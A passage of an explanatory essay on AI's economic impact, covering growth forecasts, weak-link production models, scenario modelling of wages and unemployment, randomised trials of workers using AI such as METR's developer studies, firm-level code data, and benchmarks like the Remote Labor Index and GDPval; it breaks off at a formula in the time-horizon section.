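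Aghion and Bunel compared AI with earlier technologies and estimated that it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, or 0.8 points if it matched the American digital boom around 2000. Both figures assume that AI will be a successful general-purpose technology. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) uses data on 65 American industries to estimate a gain of up to 0.9 points a year. A Goldman Sachs forecast from March 2023, included in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), put the extra growth at 1.5 points.

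A gain of 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points would be large, since total factor productivity in the United States grows by only about 1% a year. It would also require far less than AGI. In Aghion and Bunel's central case, AI is used for 30% of the economy's tasks and cuts the labour cost of each by 40%. But the gain is temporary, because growth returns to its old rate once everyone who benefits from AI has adopted it. Their formula also leaves out any help AI gives to research, which could raise growth permanently.

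### Weak links

Multiplying the affected tasks' share of GDP by their average cost savings doesn't give a reliable estimate of the gain in output when the savings are large. If AI made half of all tasks free, the effect on output would depend on how much use the economy had for unlimited amounts of what those tasks produce.

Economists handle this with a constant-elasticity production function. Take an economy with a great many equally important tasks, and let y be the amount of each task that gets done. Total output Y is then a kind of average:

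Y = [ average of y^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks are like the ingredients of a fixed recipe, and the scarcest one determines how much anyone can make. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Many models of AI use 0.5, which turns the formula into the harmonic mean:

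Y = 1 / (average of 1/y)

Suppose y starts at 1 for every task, so Y is also 1. AI then makes half the tasks free, so for those tasks y grows without limit and 1/y falls to zero. If workers stay where they are, y remains 1 in the other half, the average of 1/y is 0.5, and output doubles. If the workers from the free tasks move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets twice as much labour, the average of 1/y falls to 0.25, and output quadruples. If tasks can't substitute for one another, output doesn't change when the workers stay and doubles when they move.

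The same calculation works for other shares. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level:

| Tasks AI makes free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0, workers stay | σ = 0, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.04 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

AI could have a very large effect on the whole economy while people still did half the tasks. The remaining tasks are the weak links, which keep the effect finite and delay most of it. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, automating the first half of the tasks multiplies output by 4, and automating another 40% of all tasks multiplies it by a further 25.

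The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. If AI doubles output over ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth. If the doubling takes forty years, AI adds less than 2 points, and people might find the period fairly normal. The example also overstates AI's effect, because automated tasks would still need computers and electricity, and workers can't quickly move between occupations such as accounting and nursing.

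Weak links also limit what an uneven system gains from improving at its best tasks. Suppose AI makes half the tasks ten times as productive instead of free. If workers don't switch tasks, output rises by 82%. A further hundredfold improvement in the same tasks brings the total gain to just under 100%. Improving an AI's mathematics when it is already brilliant at it therefore adds little to the economy, whereas a mediocre ability to handle procurement or scheduling might add a lot. This gives some support to the objection from a low capability floor, though in this example people do the work that AI can't.

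In this example, Hulten's rule is accurate for a modest productivity gain but overstates the effect of a very large one. If AI makes half the tasks 30% more productive and workers can move between tasks, the rule predicts that output will rise by about 14%, close to the exact answer of 13.5%. If AI makes those tasks ten times as productive, the rule predicts that output will more than triple, but the exact answer is 2.3 times the original level.

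The results depend heavily on σ, and nobody knows its value for AI precisely. Korinek and colleagues take 0.5 from earlier work based on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a lower value, which makes weak links limit output even more. In the major American industries they studied, machine productivity on individual tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation helps mostly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, they attribute about half of past growth to automation.

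Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of the weak links are gone. For example, a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Scientific research may work the same way. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports an estimate by Ben Jones and co-authors of the effect of AI doing all non-physical research work. Output might rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where people would still have to run the experiments.

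Charles Jones adds that weak links may bring forward the dangers of AI while delaying its benefits. If a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link does a lot of damage. Jones argues that an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab. His argument implies that AI could change security before it changes the economy.

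After hearing Jones present the work, the blogger Bayesian Investor argued that weak links won't hold growth back for as long as Jones expects. In Jones's fastest scenario, where AI improves everywhere as fast as computer chips do, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, based on automation arriving earlier than Jones assumes. Jones's formula can't settle the disagreement, because the speed of automation is one of its inputs.

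### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also co-wrote the most detailed recent model, with Anton Korinek and others, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will matter, and the model's estimate of how many tasks AI affects comes from records of Claude's use. But Acemoglu and many other outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Co-author Peter McCrory said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that "it's not like an inexorable march".

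The model divides American workers into two groups, and AI affects only the 62% in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work). AI can either augment these workers, so that they get more done, or automate some of their work outright. Costs fall by the same amount in both cases, so the split between augmentation and automation hardly affects total factor productivity, but it greatly affects who receives the income. When AI automates a task, all the wages that employers used to pay for it go to the owners of capital, even if the saving is tiny.

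Cognitive workers who lose their jobs then have to look for new ones, often in unfamiliar occupations. Wages in cognitive work fall slowly, and the more slowly they fall, the more people employers lay off. Meanwhile, people demand more building, nursing and repair work as the economy grows richer. With σ at 0.5, cheap office work is a poor substitute for this work, so employment and pay in these other occupations rise.

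Korinek and colleagues ran the model with three sets of assumptions:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
| Tasks AI affects, share of economy | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of work in those tasks that uses AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
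| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
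| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Hulten's rule closely approximates the productivity gains. In the substantial scenario, it gives a gain of about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the log fall in cost. The exact solution is 2.9%. GDP rises by much more, 8.3%, mainly because automated work needs computers and other equipment, and investors supply 14% more capital than they would without AI. This is one reason the headline figure differs so much from the earlier estimates. MIT Stone Center calculates that productivity in the substantial scenario grows by an extra 0.51 percentage points a year, less than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68.

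In the modest scenario, four years of AI add about ten months of ordinary growth. In the extreme one, AI does 30% of all work in 2030, or almost half of what cognitive workers did in 2025, and the economy grows by 15% a year, compared with 4.7% in the American economy's best year of the dot-com boom. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so almost all the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would compensate cognitive workers for their losses.

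The extreme scenario does not show that AI could transform the economy without AGI, because by many definitions the AI in it is already AGI, or very nearly. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, this AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, and getting there would probably take AI that improves itself. People still do more than half of cognitive work and all physical work in this scenario, but AI does only part of what it could do. The tasks it affects make up 50% of the economy, which is 80% of all cognitive work.

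The substantial scenario is better evidence. In it, AI affects about half of cognitive work and people use it for a fifth, so it falls short of most definitions of AGI. Yet growth is more than double its normal rate, and workers' share of income falls by four points in four years, nearly as much as it did in the four decades after 1980. These effects would be large for the whole economy, though far smaller than those of an industrial revolution. The scenario's assumptions may not hold. To reach it from the mid-2026 estimates, the share of tasks that AI affects would have to double, and its use within them would have to quadruple, in three and a half years.

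Some results depend heavily on assumptions that the scenarios hold fixed. If investors are slow to supply more capital, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. If wages for cognitive work adjust immediately, they fall by 42%, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If those wages are very rigid, 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed, and the rest earn slightly more than they would without AI. The model is therefore more informative about output than about which workers are harmed and how.

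The model also leaves out robots, recessions, financial crises and catastrophic risks. Its assumptions keep the effect of AI on research small. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030, partly because physical work slows research and partly because discoveries take decades to bring benefits. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably too low, since their model does not allow better research to improve AI. Several reviewers agreed. Others doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, or considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while some thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data.

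The scenarios differ little before 2028, so for the moment national statistics can't rule any of them out.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also asked the American public for its assumptions. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

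The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. They also expect that people will use AI for 40% of what it can do, that it will cut the time for a suitable task by a third, and that about half of its work will be automation. They expect a displaced worker to need around eight months to find a new kind of job, compared with three months for an ordinary search. When Korinek and colleagues ran each respondent's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

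The match is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Korinek and colleagues used the values from the substantial scenario for everything the survey didn't ask about. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and respondents disagreed widely. About 30% expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. The middle half of the results ranged from a 3% to a 19% gain in GDP. Since most respondents are not experts on AI or economics, their answers are better evidence of what the public would find surprising than of what will happen.

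### Competence and coordination

All these models count tasks. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind argue that this leaves out how well people work together, which also affects output because most production happens in organisations. They therefore separate competence, how well someone does particular tasks, from coordination, how well they work with others. They stress that their results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

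The main example is a tiny economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing. Firms need both skills, and one can't easily replace the other, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills. A coder working alone gets 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 at both skills, which gives a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would be more competent than any person in this economy working alone, but less competent than the pair. Comparing AI with individual people, as most tests and definitions of AGI do, can therefore make it look closer to replacing an organisation than it is.

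Coordination determines how big a firm can usefully get. A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its members lose more time to meetings, misunderstandings and competing aims. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score. Ordinary workers score 0.75, which gives a best size of 6. At 0.9 it would be about 16, and at 0.99 it would be 174. At 1 the limit disappears, and above 1 a bigger firm always produces more per worker. People are unlikely to get there, because their attention is limited and much of what they know is hard to pass on. Copies of an AI model might, since they can share their complete working state and have the same objective.

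This gives two thresholds, one for task skill and one for coordination, and AI could cross either first. If AI becomes better than every person at both coding and writing but coordinates no better than before, the best AI firm still has about seven copies, and human specialists move to a smaller market that AI has not taken over. The industry's structure might not change. If AI's coordination score passes 1 in a large enough market, a single AI firm takes over all production, even if AI's task skills stay below those of the best people. AI might therefore reorganise an industry before it matches experts at any one task.

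The AI's competence matters as well as structure. In the example, AI that is highly competent but poor at coordinating still cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 0.39 times the cost of running one copy of the AI. Goods also become cheaper, so living standards would fall by less than wages, but few people would call the change minor. Even AI that matches the average person working alone cuts those wages to 2.90, although everyone keeps their job.

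Imas and colleagues think that poor coordination helps explain why such capable models have so far had so little effect on the economy. They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because agents misunderstood one another, lost information when handing over work, or failed to check the work properly. Adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Slow adoption could explain the small economic effects equally well, and the paper has no test that would distinguish between these explanations.

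The model also shows how jobs might disappear gradually or all at once. When AI gets better at tasks inside firms that employ both people and AI, the firms gradually cut their human staff. But people may also work in all-human firms that compete with all-AI firms. In one simulation, Imas and colleagues held AI's task skills constant and slowly raised its coordination score from 0.80. All twelve specialists kept their jobs until the score reached about 0.85, when the AI firms became cheaper and the human firms closed. All twelve jobs were lost long before AI reached the threshold of 1.

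## What happens when workers are given AI

Economic models of AI rely on estimates of how much it saves on each task, and the most direct way to measure this is to give AI to some workers and not to others. In a randomised trial, workers are assigned to these groups by chance, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to AI. Acemoglu's 27% estimate of labour savings is the average of two early results, a 40% cut in the time people needed for writing tasks and a 14% gain in the output of customer-support agents. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but trials have become harder to run, partly because many workers now refuse to work without AI.

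### Support agents and consultants

The customer-support result comes from a gradual rollout, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A software company gave some support agents an assistant that suggested replies during chats, and gave it to others later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) studied records on 5,179 agents and found that those with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, while customers were about as satisfied as before. New and less skilled agents resolved about a third more and the best gained almost nothing, probably because the assistant spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can even disrupt top performers' work.

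Researchers took the word "jagged", used to describe AI's uneven abilities, from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as thinking up a new shoe and planning its launch, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 40% higher. The researchers also designed one task to lie just beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet that was misleading unless they read it alongside interview notes. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. A newer model might well solve that problem, but the experiment showed that AI's effect on a job depends on the mix of tasks and on whether workers notice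 when a task is beyond the AI.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google in which 96 software engineers did the same complex task, some with three AI features and some without. AI cut the time by about 21%, though the margin of error was large.

These results show that AI has some effect on the economy before AGI, but they don't show that it has a large effect on a whole domain.

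### The developers who were slower with AI

Much of the early research on programmers used artificial tasks. In the trial with the 56% gain, which Acemoglu left out of his average, programmers built a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the model's training data. Other studies counted lines of code or submissions, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR avoided both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do real work on open-source projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed 246 bug fixes and other tasks, averaging two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI, so each developer worked both with and without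 it. Because they had listed the tasks beforehand, they couldn't look more productive by splitting a job into smaller ones.

The outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. In the trial, AI increased completion time by 19% (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterward that it had reduced it by 20%.

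The developers chose to use AI when it was allowed because they thought it was helping. Becker and colleagues reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including that the developers already knew their code extremely well, that the projects were large and had many unwritten conventions, and that the AI was often wrong. This fits Toner's point that AI does worse when much of the context is in people's heads.

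Sixteen people are a small sample, and their results varied a lot. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the data, puts the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79% and finds the trial compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of current AI. The developers' mistaken belief is still relevant because many later studies rely on people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

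### When workers won't go without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so taken at face value the trial doesn't show that AI helped. METR thinks AI probably did help, and by more than these estimates.

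The problem was selection bias, meaning that the people and tasks in the trial differed systematically from those outside it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

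This kind of selection can make a trial greatly understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four, for a total of 38 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, it will find a saving of only 10%. METR says that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing people are the heaviest users of AI.

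Higher expectations of AI were probably the main cause, but METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. There were other problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and couldn't say how long the original task had taken. These difficulties will get worse as AI improves, because it will cost more to pay people to work without it.

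### A trial with agents

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training, run as fast as possible. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

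This is a large difference between two models from the same company, and the design removes the main weaknesses of the earlier trials. Every participant could use AI, and they couldn't hold back the tasks that suited it best. A program's running time also doesn't depend on what participants believe about their own speed.

The pilot compares Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how much either model speeds people up compared with working without AI. Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as they would be without AI if Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, and 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed.

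The 1.8 figure also depends on when the measurement ends. In most optimisation work, improvements take longer and longer to find. Near the end of the eight hours, even a slightly better result might take hours of extra work, so a modest advantage in quality can look like a large advantage in speed. The measure counted only active human work, so it leaves out the money and computing power an agent uses when it runs for a long time while its user does something else.

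The task suits AI unusually well because the work is digital and anyone can check the result by running the script, the same reasons Toner gives for AI's strength at code. A 1.8-fold speed-up here does not imply the same for deciding which experiments are worth running, let alone for work outside AI research. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. The pilot is best read as evidence that newer agents can greatly speed up one suitable kind of work, and others could apply its method to more tasks.

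### What people report

Workers report much larger time savings in surveys. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast, a time saving of 67%. The 18% saving in METR's second trial is a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the survey covered other people and somewhat newer tools, and the trial probably understates the savings. Still, a threefold speed-up is hard to reconcile with what anyone had measured at the time.

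Speed is also the wrong measure for many purposes. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes. Without AI, the dashboard would have taken far longer, and the researcher might not have bothered because it isn't very important. METR therefore also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

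Even these estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

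METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. Because people had chosen which tasks to give the agent, METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the gain to their work as a whole.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in September, has the same weakness. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, the scientists believed AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

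No comparison group of scientists worked without AI, so the seven hours saved are based on each scientist's guess about how long the same work would have taken without it. METR's developers were wrong by about 40 percentage points on a similar question, even though they had just done the same kind of work with and without AI. The scientists also came from online panels, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these may contain a larger share of frequent AI users than science as a whole. Of the scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left.

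The survey is more informative about what now slows the work. About 44% of respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These answers are also self-reports, but people can more easily notice a growing backlog than imagine a week without AI. The backlog might have grown for other reasons, such as funding cuts, but one would expect it to grow if AI sped up thinking and writing but not laboratory work, which would then limit the pace of research.

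Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, as saying that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Usage logs show the same pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. Two of the three authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the third is a paid contractor there. But the logs record what people did, so they don't depend on memory.

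A well-known 2024 paper that seemed to offer much stronger evidence is unreliable. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a student at MIT, reported that AI had greatly increased the number of new materials that scientists at a large company discovered. MIT later said it had "no confidence" in the data or in the truth of the research, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Some older articles still cite the paper.

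### More code, but not much more software

Trials usually measure individual workers on a single task, but a company's output depends on many people whose tasks fit together. To study whole firms, researchers have to compare companies that adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton (2026) did this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from 718 firms up to March 2026. The records cover both coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, and agents, which carry out longer tasks partly on their own.

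| Change after a firm adopts AI | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Submissions for review | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed work and projects | small, not significant | small, not significant |

Firms wrote much more code with AI agents but did not clearly finish more software. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase in finished output of more than 12%. They trace the gap to code review, in which one programmer checks another's work before it goes into use. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed changes.

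The method assumes that early and late adopters would have developed alike without AI, so its results are less reliable than those from random assignment. It also counts a firm as an adopter even if only some of its programmers use the tools, so the effect on each user is probably larger than the estimate.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar pattern with bigger numbers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than developers without it. More new apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. A 30% increase in releases would be a large effect on software if the releases were as useful as before, but the download figures give some reason to doubt that.

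AI companies may be further ahead. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study in which METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on which benchmarks are used, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

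Here too, the amount of code has grown much faster than the results it is meant to produce. Anthropic said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold. If both estimates are roughly right, AI has already had a large effect on at least one field, AI research. This is difficult for outsiders to confirm because the companies hold the best data.

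### Hiring and newer models

Trials can't show what AI does to hiring. Everyone in a trial already has a job or a paid task, so people whom a company decides not to hire never appear in the data. Most trials also end before an employer would change its plans. Chen and Stratton's records cover years instead of weeks, and they found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a 10% cut would be compatible with their results. Total headcount can also stay the same while hiring changes, for example when a firm replaces departing juniors with experienced engineers. That is one reason economists look for effects on young workers in national data.

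A trial inside one company can't show what happens when its competitors get the same tools. A firm that becomes 20% faster than its rivals may take their customers, but if every firm becomes 20% faster, prices may fall instead. Whether the industry then needs more or fewer people depends on how much more its customers buy.

The results also go out of date quickly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised trial of an AI agent at Alibaba. For 17 days, 302 customer-service workers supervised the agent on suitable chats and handled the rest themselves, while 345 others handled all of their chats themselves. Alibaba ran the trial in August 2024, but the paper came out in May 2026, after several generations of better models. The company gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, so no group without it was left for a longer comparison.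 A fixed task like METR's is easier to repeat with each new model, as long as it stays hard enough to tell the models apart.

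## Tests of AI on complete pieces of work

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems, let researchers test each new model much faster than trials of workers using AI do. But most benchmarks measure what AI does alone, and a high score is useful evidence about security or the economy only if it predicts what happens outside the test.

Early benchmarks for language models were mostly exams that a computer could mark against known answers. Models came to do very well on them, while the economy changed much less. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI give three reasons for this gap. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to tell new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. And AI companies sometimes train their models specifically to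 do well on benchmarks.

An exam question also comes with everything needed to answer it, whereas a designer redoing a client's bathroom has to interpret the brief, reconcile the measurements with the photographs and deliver files the client can open. Newer benchmarks therefore require AI systems to produce the finished product.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. They bought samples of the freelancers' past work and discarded any that were unsuitable for a test. They also added a few dozen projects from other sources, for a total of 240.

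Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One client wants a model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and another, a tree-care company, wants a 60-second animated advertisement. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

The agent gets the brief and the files and works alone. Three people then compare its product with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In the first round, the judges agreed with one another 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because almost every product failed, and judges who rejected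 everything would have agreed 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores for July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives those for November:

| Published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
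| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

If all 240 projects count, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99 of them, Opus 5.5 on 51 and Astra on 50. With so few projects, chance could move a score near 40% by about six percentage points either way. The one-project gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is therefore not meaningful, but Fable 5.2's lead and the rise from 2.5% in 13 months are too large to be due to chance.

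In 2025 many of the failures were crude, such as an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the products, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or empty files in 18%. By July 2026 the faults were often subtler. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were still unprofessional.

The 41% automation rate applies to a selected set of freelance projects, not to all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Freelance projects can also be described in writing and handed to a stranger, unlike much of what employees do. The rate gives every project equal weight, whatever its price. The projects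 that Manus completed in 2025 made up 2.5% of the total number but only 1.2% of the total value.

### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers more ordinary professional work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The best models of October 2025 were approaching the experts in the quality of their work, and scores had been rising roughly linearly.

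In the same month, the best agent on the RLI managed 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of work in each benchmark. GDPval tests work common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while the RLI tests whole projects and includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. Someone who looked only at GDPval might have expected AI to replace office workers soon, or almost nobody if they looked only at the RLI.

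The most recent GDPval figures come from a variant called GDPval-AA. Brandrums, a business guide to Fable 5, lists that model at 1932 points in June 2026 and its nearest rival at 1890. These are Elo ratings, which rank competitors by head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. On the usual scale, a 42-point lead means winning about 56% of the time. The ratings can't be compared with the RLI's 41% because they measure which model does better work, not how often either matches a professional.

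### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in the hours a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed at a given rate. People usually quote the time horizon for a 50% success rate.

METR (2026) described the method in March. The test set then had about 230 tasks, which took people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Skilled people did many of them against the clock, and researchers estimated the length of the rest. Each model typically tried each task eight times, and every attempt either passed or failed. METR then fitted a curve to the results:

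p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

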